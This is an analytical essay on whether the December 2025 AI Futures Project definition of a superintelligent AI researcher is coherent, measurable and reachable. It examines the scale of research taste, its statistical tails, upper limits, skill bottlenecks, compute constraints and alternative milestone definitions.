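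Suppose an AI was one standard deviation below the median researcher in mid-September 2026 and gains five standard deviations a year. It needs to gain 4.09 standard deviations to become a SAR, which takes about ten months, until July 2027. If it had started level with the median researcher, it would become a SAR in late April. If it had started one standard deviation below but the top researcher were the best of 10,000 people instead of 1,000, it would need until late August.

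The full model's median date for a SAR, February 2027, was earlier than the straight-line method's, partly because of the starting level. In the median simulation, AIs had matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026, a higher level than the straight-line method usually assumed. The full model also allowed automation to increase the pace further.

This starting level was a big change from a year before. Under Kokotajlo's default settings in December 2025, AIs had the median researcher's taste in May 2030, when they made coding about ten times as fast. He thought this combination sounded about right.

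The multiple doesn't affect the forecast for a SAR, because a SAR is defined by the level of the top human researcher. The number of gaps in the SIAR definition therefore can't explain why the forecasters brought their SAR dates forward. Methods that don't use the scale also gave similar dates. For example, extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated to various degrees gave late 2027.

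The speed of improvement matters much more. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised his estimate of how quickly AIs gain research taste because of early results from a taste test by P-Zero Research. His estimate rose from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, while Halstead's was 2.69 and Kokotajlo's was 3. Halstead also cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

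These estimates, together with the top-to-median ratio, help determine whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate. In the December model, taste had to double 0.315 times per doubling of effective compute to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If Lifland's previous values of 2.1 for speed and 3.7 for the ratio correspond to the model's median of 0.248, the August estimates give the results below.

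| Forecaster | Speed of taste improvement | Top-to-median ratio | Taste doublings per doubling of effective compute | Does taste alone accelerate progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | No |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | Yes |

The comparison keeps the threshold of 0.315 for all three, though they may also disagree about how quickly ideas become harder to find. The multiple doesn't appear in the calculation. The December model first calculates how AIs' taste changes over time, then checks when it reaches (1 + *k*) × 3.09 standard deviations, so changing *k* doesn't change that path. By contrast, a higher top-to-median ratio makes each standard deviation more valuable, which speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

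The choice of *k* affects the date of a SIAR less if progress accelerates. With a ratio of 4, each gap is two doublings of taste. Each additional gap would therefore delay a SIAR by six months at the recent rate in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, one doubling every three months, and by more than two years at the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months.

Extending the straight-line example gives a similar result. An AI that became a SAR in July 2027 and kept gaining five standard deviations a year would be one gap above the top researcher in February 2028, two gaps above in October 2028 and three in May 2029. But assuming a constant pace is much less natural once AIs can do all the research. Lifland and colleagues therefore use the full model, in which automation changes the pace, to forecast what happens after a SAR.

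## Whether the scale can be extended beyond the best human

The December 2025 model puts a SIAR 9.27 standard deviations above the median researcher, with about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The second figure assumes that each standard deviation keeps multiplying taste by about 1.53, far beyond the level of any real researcher. Even the best of 10,000 people is usually less than four standard deviations above the median, so nobody can test the rule on people that far above the median. AIs may still be able to become 14 times as good as the top researcher, but the evidence for this is indirect.

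### Constant gains per standard deviation

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned the rule in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He wrote that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times better. A member of the modelling team replied that the rule is a good approximation around the human range, and that in the model the gains shrink as AIs approach an upper limit on taste. The team member cited the survey of 12 people as support, but that survey only covers researchers up to the top of a company, and a SIAR is another six standard deviations above that level.

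Kwa's question matters more for the wording of the definition than for the forecast dates. The dates depend on how fast AIs' taste grows with effective compute, which in the median case is 0.248 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. If a standard deviation were worth twice as many doublings of taste, but AIs gained standard deviations half as fast, they would still reach any given level of taste on the same date.

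The forecast therefore depends on AIs' taste continuing to grow at the same rate for about 15 doublings of effective compute beyond the top researcher, not on the existence of a human nine standard deviations above the median. Evaluators can test whether the growth continues at that rate as AIs improve. For now, the rate is estimated from how quickly AIs have moved through the human range on other measures, and it could differ above that range.

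Tom Davidson faced a similar problem in his takeoff model. Perhaps no number of average researchers could match one genius, so he instead asks how many would match someone slightly better than average. He then assumes that each further step of the same size multiplies research speed by the same factor. In his example, one standard deviation of ability is worth having three times as many researchers, which speeds up research 1.5 times. Nine such steps would speed it up 38 times (1.5⁹), as much as having nearly 20,000 times as many researchers. Each step is plausible on its own, but evidence from human researchers could support only the first three or four.

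Kwa avoided the assumption in his own forecasting model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the December 2025 model, and doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. In most of its simulations, research output still grows 300 to 3,000 times by 2035, so very fast progress doesn't depend on extending the taste scale. But Kwa regards the model as a forecast of when a SAR will arrive, not of what happens afterwards, because superhuman taste could then make progress much faster.

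### What an upper limit would do

An upper limit on taste makes a SIAR impossible only if the limit is below about 14 times the top researcher's level. A limit above that still makes a SIAR harder to reach, because the gains shrink as an AI gets close to the limit.

A simple curve shows the size of the effect. Suppose an AI would have *E* times the top researcher's taste without a limit, and the limit is *L* times that researcher's taste. Let the AI's actual taste be *E* × *L*/(*E* + *L*). This is close to *E* when *E* is much smaller than *L*, and it never exceeds *L*. The table shows how far an AI would have to progress to reach 14 times the top researcher's taste, using the December model's ratio of 3.7 and its rate of 0.248.

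| Limit, relative to the top researcher | Gaps of progress needed for a SIAR | Extra effective compute because of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 1.06 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 | 1.8 times |
| 30 times | 2.5 | 12 times |
| 20 times | 2.9 | 100 times |
| 15 times | 3.9 | 18,000 times |
| 10 times | Impossible | Impossible |

A limit hardly matters unless it is within a factor of two or three of a SIAR's level. The AI Futures Project reports that limits usually have little effect on the takeoff to ASI beyond slowing it somewhat, so in most of its simulations the limit must be well above that level.

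Reaching a limit on taste is different from a takeoff that fizzles out because ideas become too hard to find. More hardware can restart a takeoff that has fizzled out, but if an AI's taste has reached a true limit, more hardware only lets the company run more experiments with the same taste.

### The argument for headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a lot of room above the best human for two main reasons. They see no sharp levelling off among the best researchers, and they know of no reason why humans should be near the limits of intelligence.

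The first reason has some force. If there were a limit just above the best researchers, the very good and the best would probably be close in ability, but people at AI companies report a large difference between them. We can't infer from this how far away the limit is, though, since today's researchers could be well spread out whether it was at five times the top researcher's level or 5,000 times.

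To estimate the distance, they use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The Great Pyramid, for example, has stood for thousands of years, so it will probably stand for thousands more. By analogy, they suggest that the human maximum could be about as far above today's top geniuses as those geniuses are above their more normal peers.

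This estimate depends heavily on who counts as a normal peer. If the peers are median researchers at a leading company, the human maximum is 3.25 times the top researcher's level, or one gap above it. If they are median AI researchers worldwide, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland guess to be 3 to 10 times worse than the company's median, the maximum is about 10 to 33 times the top researcher's level, or two to three gaps above it. If they are ordinary people, who basically can't do AI research, the method gives no finite answer. A SIAR needs two gaps, so the analogy can put it inside or outside the human maximum, depending on the peers chosen.

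Lindy's law is also better justified for leaves than for skill. Someone who comes across a pile of leaves is about equally likely to find it early or late in its lifespan, so its age is evidence about how long it will last. There is no comparable reason to think that the best human is at a random point between ordinary people and the limit.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the argument highly speculative. They are confident only that the limit is probably not exactly at the level of the best person measured so far. That claim is reasonable, but it would also be true if the limit were 20% above the top researcher.

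They expect still more room for AIs, because human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds. Large numbers of AI researchers could vary the size of an AI's "brain", its architecture and the way it learns. This is a better argument for a SIAR than the one from human variation, since an AI doesn't have to resemble any human who could exist. But it doesn't show how much more room there is, and they compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand, then wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

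### A thousand or a million Earths

Kokotajlo and Lifland's most concrete claim about headroom is that a thousand or a million Earths might include someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best people. Whether this is plausible depends on how quickly people become rarer at higher levels of ability.

Under the December model's lognormal distribution, someone ten times as good as the top researcher would be 5.4 standard deviations above the top researcher and 8.5 above the median. Only about one researcher in 10¹⁷ would be that good. If each Earth had one leading company with 1,000 researchers, finding such a person would take more than 100 trillion Earths.

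The claim is more plausible if researchers are drawn from the whole field. Suppose each Earth has 100,000 AI researchers, and the median researcher at a leading company has 10 times the taste of the field's median, the highest ratio Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest. The best researcher is then 32.5 times as good as the field's median, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 2.3. The best researcher on a million Earths would be about 7 times as good as the best on one. With their lower ratio of 3, the figure falls to 3.7.

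Such people are much more common under a power law, where the share of people above a level *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*) for some exponent *a*. With *M* times as many people, the share above the best person's level is 1/*M* as large, so the best person is *M*^(1/*a*) times as good. For a million Earths to produce someone ten times as good as the best person on one Earth, 10^(6/*a*) must equal 10, so *a* must be 6, while a thousand Earths would be enough if *a* were 3.

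These exponents are realistic given the December model's figures. Half of all researchers are above the median and one in 1,000 is at or above the top researcher's level, so the share falls by a factor of 500 while taste rises by a factor of 3.7. This gives an exponent of log 500/log 3.7, or about 4.75. Someone ten times as good as the top researcher would turn up once in about 56,000 Earths, and someone 14 times as good, two gaps above the top, once in 500², or 250,000, Earths.

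| Earths, each with a company of 1,000 researchers | Best researcher relative to the best on one Earth, lognormal | Same, power law with exponent 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 4.3 times |
| 1 million | 3.4 times | 18 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 times | 3,800 times |

The many-Earths claim fits a power law well, but it conflicts with the lognormal distribution that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume elsewhere in the same forecast. Lindy's law also fits a power law better than a lognormal. When lifespans follow a power law, something that has survived to any age has the same chance of reaching twice that age, whereas under a lognormal that chance falls with age.

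The inconsistency weakens the many-Earths comparison as a reason to think that a SIAR is within the range of possible humans. It doesn't affect their calculated dates, because none of the formulas uses the comparison.

Power laws can't continue forever either. Lotka's count of scientific publications corresponds to an exponent of 1. If that held without limit, the most productive chemist on a million Earths would publish about a million times as many papers as the most productive one on ours, which is more than anyone could write in a lifetime. Research taste doesn't have such an obvious limit, but a power law that fits ordinary researchers could still stop holding well before a SIAR's level.

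### Why surveys can't settle the shape of the tail

If evaluators could measure the research taste of 300 people precisely, they could probably rule out a power law that starts at the median, because it differs noticeably from a lognormal distribution around the 90th percentile. They couldn't rule out a power law that starts higher up.

For example, suppose taste is lognormal for 99% of researchers but changes smoothly into a power law, with an exponent of about 6.3, for the top 1%. The best of 1,000 researchers would then be 3.9 times as good as the median, about 4% more than the 3.7 times under a pure lognormal. But the best researcher on a million Earths would be 9 times as good as the best on one Earth, instead of 3.4 times.

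Only about three of the 300 people would be in the top 1%, far too few to detect such a small difference. Even if taste were exactly lognormal, the best researcher's taste would vary by chance, from 3.3 to 4.8 times the median in most companies of 1,000.

Real surveys also collect opinions instead of measuring taste. Asking several hundred people instead of 8 or 12 would show more reliably what researchers believe about their colleagues. But none of the respondents has worked with a one-in-a-billion researcher, so their answers would still contain almost no information about people that rare.

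### Why returns might flatten

One reason to expect smaller gains above the human range is that a researcher can't learn from more experiments than the company runs. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time, and its superstar researcher learns something useful from three of them. A perfect researcher would learn from all ten, only 3.3 times as many. An AI therefore couldn't become 14 times as good just by picking successful experiments more often. Each success would also have to be about four times as valuable, perhaps because the AI asks more important questions, or the AI would have to get the same answers from much smaller experiments.

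AIs may be able to surpass the best human researchers by learning the same things from smaller experiments. Many experiments at AI companies are large because nobody knows how to do this. But it is a different kind of improvement from avoiding bad experiments, which is what separates good researchers from average ones, so gains could slow once AIs rarely choose a bad experiment.

Second Thoughts argues more generally that each further improvement may require vastly more thought, because the number of possible plans grows explosively with the complexity of a problem, and that humans may already be near the point where more thought stops being worthwhile. Computers beat people at multiplication by an astronomical factor, but their lead in chess is much smaller. Even after analysing chess openings extensively, they mostly choose the ones people have played for decades. AI research is more open-ended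 than chess, so an AI's advantage there could be smaller still.

The essay considers two possibilities for a superintelligent AI working on AI development. In one, progress depends on a long series of small results that nobody can skip, and the AI is perhaps three times as productive as people. In the other, people constantly miss breakthroughs that the available data would support, and the AI is perhaps a thousand times as productive. If each gap is a factor of 3.7, the AI is about 0.8 gaps above people in the first case and 5.3 in the second. A SIAR would be impossible in the first case and well below the limit in the second.

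The essay was written in the time of GPT-4, when AIs couldn't handle large programming projects, and it treats their weakness at open-ended work as possibly temporary. Since then, Claude Opus 5.5 has beaten the best human attempts at designing experiments in *TasteVal*. This is evidence against a limit on AI ability far below the best humans. But the test can't establish whether Opus 5.5 is better than a company's top researcher, so it provides little evidence about what happens above that level.

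Returns could also rise before they flatten. A commenter on Davidson's model suggested that an AI smarter than every human would easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone before it to find. Davidson called the argument interesting. If the argument is right, the first gap above the top researcher could be easier to cross than the model assumes, even if later gaps are harder.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology. Each type of engine improved until it reached its fundamental limits, and then a better type replaced it. The record stalled at about 3,500 km/h, partly because there wasn't enough economic or political will to build anything faster. If research taste follows this pattern, the best humans may be near the limit for human brains without being near the limit for AIs.

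### How far away the limits are

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the limits directly in a paper on how far AI could improve its own software. They estimated that the most efficient possible learning system would be 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as the human brain. At the recent pace, that is about 4 to 10 years of AI progress.

A critic objected in the comments that the paper gave no good reason for this range. For example, the paper estimated that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain it. The critic also worried that a long paper with equations and simulations would make readers think there was more evidence than there was.

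Davidson replied that he had asked knowledgeable people to guess how large various improvements could be and had others review the results. He agreed that this part was especially uncertain and that he had probably understated the uncertainty. Some improvements, he conceded, could be larger than his upper estimates. But he thought guesses were still useful, and he pointed out that progress might stall before it reached any limit. Both points are fair, but only the first helps to locate the limit.

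Whether a SIAR is possible depends on the lower end of the range, although the dispute was mostly about the upper end. The December model's rate of 0.248 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute allows a rough conversion. If an AI as efficient as the human brain has the top researcher's taste, making it 10,000 times as efficient would make its taste about 10 times as good. That is slightly less than the 14 times a SIAR needs, and the company could make up the difference with about four times as much training compute. Making the AI 10 billion times as efficient would make its taste about 300 times as good.

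Other models set very different limits. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI and the economy, caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level by default, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. Davidson's earlier takeoff model sets the cap at a trillion times. The table converts all of these limits in the same way. For the two that start from today's software, the conversion assumes that AIs already have the median researcher's taste.

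| Limit on software | Highest possible taste relative to the top researcher |
|---|---|
| GATE: 10,000 times today's efficiency | 2.6 times |
| Davidson and Houlden, low: 10,000 times the brain's efficiency | 10 times |
| Davidson and Houlden, high: 10 billion times the brain's efficiency | 300 times |
| Davidson's earlier model: 1 trillion times today's efficiency | 260 times |

Better software alone would therefore be enough for a SIAR under the two higher limits but not under the two lower ones. The conversion assumes that taste keeps growing at a constant rate up to the limit, so the actual maximum could be lower in every row.

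### Advances that no human could make

Even if AIs can improve without limit, the scale may stop having a clear meaning. An AI that needs 20 chip-days of experiments where the top researcher needs 270 is about 14 times as good, but this comparison works only for advances that both could eventually make.

In some fields, people may never match AIs, however long they work. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best programs. They expect AIs to make discoveries that human civilisation never could, which would make the progress multiplier infinite in some fields. They aren't sure how to handle this, and suggest treating an enormous multiplier as a kind of average across fields where the AI is 1,000 times faster and fields where people would never succeed.

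A milder form of the same problem appears even with advances that people can still make. Suppose a harder advance would take the top researcher 27,000 chip-days but the AI only 200. The AI is 135 times as good on that problem, although it was only 14 times as good on the easier one. Both results are correct, so an evaluator would have to choose which problems to use before determining whether an AI is a SIAR.

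## What the definition leaves out

The SIAR definition gives every researcher, human or AI, a single level of skill. It leaves out how much an AI's skill varies from task to task, how well its copies work with people and with each other, and how much computing power the company has. Two AIs at the same distance above the top researcher could therefore speed up research by very different amounts. The definition also includes no test, and no human researchers are at that level to compare an AI with.

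### Uneven skills

An AI might be far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at judging whether a new model's essays have improved. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the April 2025 forecast, argues that such weaknesses would prevent the enormous speedups predicted in the forecast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if 1% of the work stays as slow as before, the whole process can become at most 100 times as fast, however quickly the rest goes.

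High progress multipliers leave little time for work that AI can't speed up. In a 40-hour week, the forecast's multiplier of 25 for a SAR allows 96 minutes of such work, the multiplier of 250 for a SIAR allows less than 10 minutes, and the multiplier of 2,000 for ASI allows 72 seconds.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection by pointing out that better experiments can make up for slow implementation. The critic replied that AI research involves many activities, and that good experiments can't make up for weakness in all of them.

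Ryan Greenblatt gave a better answer in the discussion under the critique. He took each milestone to refer to the AI's weakest necessary skill. On his reading, a SAR has to outperform human researchers even at the task that would otherwise hold up progress, and a SIAR needs its two-gap lead despite any such bottleneck. The critic agreed that the objection had come mainly from misunderstanding the milestones. One of the forecasters thought Greenblatt's reading was slightly too strict, because a SAR could be a little worse than people at a few activities and still do the whole job much faster.

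This answer makes the milestones harder to reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate was that people would need 4 years (80% interval 1.5 to 10 years) to get from a superhuman coder to a SAR, unless the first superhuman coder was already a SAR. The critic thought this was too short if a SAR could not have any serious weaknesses. Greenblatt thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, so on balance he expected a slower takeoff.

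A milestone's date can shift by years depending on whether it is based on the average of an AI's skills or on its weakest skill. Suppose AI research needed only two skills, choosing experiments and judging the quality of a model's writing. In January 2028, an AI is one top-to-median gap above the top researcher at choosing experiments and gains two gaps a year. Its skill at judging writing is only at the median researcher's level, one gap below the top, and improves by one gap a year.

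| Reading | SAR | SIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two skills | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| Weakest skill | January 2029 | January 2031 |

If each gap is a factor of 3.7, in May 2029 this AI would be about 120 times as good as the top researcher at choosing experiments but only 1.5 times as good at judging writing. If strength in one skill fully makes up for weakness in the other, the average is the right measure, and the AI's work is worth 14 times the top researcher's. If each skill accounts for half of the work and neither can replace the other, Amdahl's law applies, and the AI is about 3 times as productive as the top researcher.

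The weakest-skill reading also has a drawback. By January 2031, the AI would be seven gaps above the top researcher at choosing experiments, so much of the acceleration people associate with a SIAR might already have happened.

Lifland expects AIs' skills to be more even across tasks than the critic does. A coding project that takes people months has few intermediate results that are easy to check, so training an AI to do it is hard in much the same way as training it for vaguer work. An AI that can handle such projects should therefore not be far behind at other tasks. The 2026 tests give this only limited support, since AIs did well at designing experiments but poorly at proposing research ideas.

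The December 2025 version applies the weakest-skill reading to coding, because a SIAR must be able to replace all the company's coders however good its research taste is. But the definition treats research taste as one quantity, although an AI can be strong in one part of it and weak in another.

The December version also weakens one of Greenblatt's replies. A critic imagined 200 activities, including ten at which AI was little or no better than people. If those ten made up 1% of the work, progress could become at most 100 times as fast. Greenblatt answered that a SAR works 30 times as fast as people, so the limit would be 3,000 even if it did those ten activities no better than people. That follows from the April definition, but the December version has no speed requirement, although AIs would probably still be much faster than people.

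### Which work counts as AI research

Finding an AI's weakest necessary skill requires a list of the necessary skills. The critic knew of no serious attempt to write a complete list, though Lifland thought Epoch AI had made a decent start. Besides designing and running experiments, the critic mentions collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. The critic also predicts that the list will grow, because fields such as law and business planning may each need their own data and their own experts to judge the results.

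Lifland replied that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AIs better at AI research. He would treat data collection separately, and he said he hadn't put much effort into drawing the exact boundary. He expected the boundary to matter less than the critic thought, because he considers research taste the key skill and thinks it transfers fairly well between areas.

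Data could still be a serious constraint. The AI Futures Project says its December model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought modelling data properly would probably lengthen timelines a bit. His median forecast was mid-2032, compared with the model's late 2030, mainly for this reason and because the model might contain unknown mistakes.

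Greenblatt read the definition much more broadly. He thought a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. He reasoned that an AI can't surpass the best researchers without learning about as efficiently as people do, and that an AI that learns that efficiently can quickly pick up most other skills. The critic was startled by this and thought "superhuman AI researcher" was a very bad name for such a general system.

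The critic also wondered why vision should be an exception, arguing that if a SAR needs to be an excellent writer to improve future models' writing, it should need excellent vision to improve their vision. Greenblatt answered that it needs neither, since human researchers have improved AIs' writing without being great writers. He expected a SAR to be good at most things because of how it learns, and thought vision might turn out to be harder.

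The scope of the definition affects the order of the milestones. If Greenblatt is right, a SAR is already close to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), so TED-AI will almost certainly arrive before a SIAR. But if AI research requires only a narrow set of skills, an AI could become a SIAR while still worse than people at many office jobs.

### Shared blind spots

A company that raised all of its researchers to the level of the best one would still have people with different ideas and weaknesses, a variety it might lose if it replaced them with copies of one AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this loss would reduce a SAR company's pace of research to between 0.28 and 0.95 times what it would otherwise be. For a superhuman coder they use a range of 0.8 to 1, and note that the coder could still ask human colleagues for a fresh view.

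If each top-to-median gap multiplies the pace of research by 3.25, a reduction to 0.28 is equivalent to losing slightly more than one gap. Compared with a varied team of equally skilled researchers, a SIAR workforce would then lose about half of its two-gap lead over the top human. A reduction to 0.95 would be equivalent to losing less than a twentieth of a gap.

An individual's skill doesn't show whether a group of researchers would all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three researchers overlooks a fatal flaw in a planned experiment 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it only 0.8% of the time. An AI that overlooks the flaw 5% of the time is a much better reviewer than any one of them. But if its copies all have the same blind spot, a group of three copies, or a thousand, still overlooks the flaw 5% of the time.

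Real people's mistakes overlap, and a company could give copies different instructions or train several different models, so the true difference would be smaller. The April definition requires varied expertise, but this helps only partly, because an AI can know every speciality and still make the same kind of mistake in all of them.

In effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same discount to a SIAR as to a SAR. A SIAR might have fewer blind spots than a SAR, but people would also find the remaining ones harder to notice.

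### Working with people

The definition compares AIs working alone with people working alone, but a company can use both. Suppose there are ten possible experiments. The human researchers recognise three that are worth running, and the AI recognises five, including two of the same ones. The AI is better at this, but together they find six, so without the people the company would miss one useful experiment.

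Contributions to joint work can also add up to more than 100% when each is measured by how much output would fall without it. In an example from the blog Planned Obsolescence, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because the machines can't run a farm by themselves.

An AI could match the taste of a whole company of top researchers, as the detailed definition requires, while people still improved its work. It would then not fit the AI Futures Project's description of a SAR as an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete. The modelling team acknowledged that it doesn't really model how human and AI taste might complement each other. In the model, AIs replace the people they surpass.

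Chess suggests that the benefit of people and computers working together may not last. According to Planned Obsolescence, computers playing alone would now beat teams of people and computers on the same budget, and the best a human partner can do is defer to the computer on every move. If research goes the same way, people might contribute to a SAR's work but not to a SIAR's.

Averaging everyone's taste understates the influence of research leaders, and the same applies to AIs. A SIAR that only selects experiments for projects chosen by human executives would contribute much less than an equally skilled SIAR that chooses the projects.

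### Computing power

Because the definition measures skill apart from computing power, two companies with equally good SIARs can progress at very different speeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose research needs more computing power. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's chips would need a year to make the progress its rival makes in less than five months.

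The difference could be larger once AIs do all the thinking and only experiments limit the pace. By default, the December model then makes the pace proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.65, so a company with a tenth of another's chips would progress 22% as fast.

Greenblatt thought that any convincing objection to very large speedups had to be about computing power. He gave the example of pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that it needs no computing power for experiments. If there were a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, he would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast. AI research differs because researchers often have to wait for experiments.

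Better research taste can partly make up for having fewer chips. Greenblatt guessed that the best employee at an AI company is about 10 times as good at using computing power as the median one, which would make a SIAR 100 times as good as the best employee. The December estimate of 14 times is lower but still a large advantage. If experiments alone limited both companies, one with a SAR would need nearly 60 times as many chips to keep up with one that had a SIAR, under the model's default exponent.

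The December definition depends partly on computing power, because a SIAR may use at most 1% of the company's chips for research taste. The same AI can therefore be a SIAR at one company and not at another. For example, an AI that needs 50,000 chips to reach the required level qualifies at a company with 10 million chips, where this is 0.5% of the total, but not at a company with 1 million, where it is 5%.

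### Discoveries beyond human reach

If a SIAR solves problems that people never would, its lead over the top human researcher depends on how an evaluator combines results on those problems with results on ordinary ones.

Suppose an AI is twice as good as the top researcher on nine problems and solves a tenth problem that no human ever would. The average ratio of the AI's performance to the researcher's is infinite, so this one discovery would put the AI past any threshold. The median ratio is 2, and so is the average without the tenth problem, so neither reflects what may be the AI's most important work.

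The December version avoids the infinite ratio if some possible human could have made the discovery, because the AI's score then depends on how rare such a person would be. But nobody could estimate that rarity for a discovery that no real person has come close to making.

### What an observer could check

No company could carry out the December definition's comparison for a SIAR, because there are no researchers nine standard deviations above the median.

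An evaluator would also need a scale that shows how much better one AI is than another. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. One more point on a benchmark can reflect a large or small improvement in ability, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Benchmarks can often show which of two AIs is better, but a milestone set at twice the gap between top and median researchers also depends on how much better it is.

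Chip-days of experiments are a more meaningful unit, at least for a chosen set of tasks, and they allow an indirect test. Evaluators could first find an AI that matches top researchers, then compare each new AI with the one before it. If four successive AIs each needed half as much computing power as their predecessor to get the same results, the last would be 16 times as good as the top researcher, enough for a SIAR. But errors would compound, so if each comparison overstated the newer AI's ability by 20%, the last AI would actually be less than 8 times as good.

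Even the first step may be difficult. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that by 2027 METR would basically have given up measuring the length of tasks AIs can do, because collecting human results for comparison gets exponentially more expensive as tasks get longer.

Some tests wouldn't need a human as capable as the AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training AIs to predict the results of experiments before they run, or to predict the most promising breakthroughs of the previous six months without having seen them. Evaluators could use the same tasks as tests. Scores for predicting experiments wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion, but predicting breakthroughs rewards an AI for agreeing with human researchers, so an AI with better ideas that nobody had tried might get a low score.

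Evidence from inside companies has other problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR's later investigation of Anthropic drew on much more, including performance data on unreleased models, staffing figures and interviews with roughly 15 employees. But as Lorica notes, the evaluators still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

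Better access would show more reliably how fast a company is progressing, but not necessarily why. Better research taste, more copies of an AI and more chips can all produce the same acceleration, but only better research taste brings an AI closer to being a SIAR under the December definition.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* suggests tracking how many kinds of research work AI speeds up by 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times, and how much human supervision each still needs. This would help show whether weak skills are holding AIs back, though it wouldn't identify a SIAR. If AI helped enormously with a few tasks but the list of those tasks stopped growing, a SIAR in the weakest-skill sense would probably still be far away.

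## Other ways to set a milestone above the best human

Other milestones for very advanced AI compare it with groups of people, measure the pace of research, or make no comparison with people. Most set the bar no higher than the best human or measure something other than research skill.

### Outperforming everyone

A common approach is to rate an AI by the share of people it outperforms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares AIs with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. The highest level, "superhuman", requires outperforming all humans. An AI that does this across a wide range of mental tasks is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

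The scale has no level above that, so it can't distinguish an AI slightly better than every researcher from a SIAR. The chess engine Stockfish is at the top level and would still be there if it lost 800 rating points. The boundary below the top level is also unclear, because Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level down, though both beat the leading human players of their day.

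In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) outline, but do not propose, a test that would compare AIs with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. They consider requiring an AI to match the best person in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If ability follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile in a sample of 1,000 people will usually be within 0.15 standard deviations of the population's 99th percentile. The best person's ability varies much more from sample to sample, as the top researcher's does from company to company.

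*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat groups of experts by a statistically significant margin, among other conditions. Significance measures how certain a lead is, so even a small lead can pass if it is measured on enough tasks. Suppose an AI scores one point higher than the experts on average, and its lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 tasks, the lead is half a standard error, which isn't significant, but with 400 tasks it is two standard errors, which is.

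A bigger comparison group raises the bar more reliably. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, sets ASI above what large groups of experts can do. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI to solve the problem. This milestone is far above any individual, but it combines skill with headcount and speed, and nobody can assemble such a group.

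### The effect on research speed

A forecaster could define a milestone by the pace of progress instead of people's abilities, such as an AI that makes software improve 100 times as fast. METR (2025) used a threefold increase in the overall pace of AI progress as a milestone because it might indicate truly transformative effects on research. Such a milestone applies at any level of ability, and companies can estimate their current pace, though only roughly. METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its historical rate, but Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

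The size of a speed-up depends on whether progress means software progress alone or overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software and computing power have each contributed half of recent progress. Under that assumption, if a company's hardware stays fixed and its software improves 100 times as fast, overall progress is only 50 times as fast.

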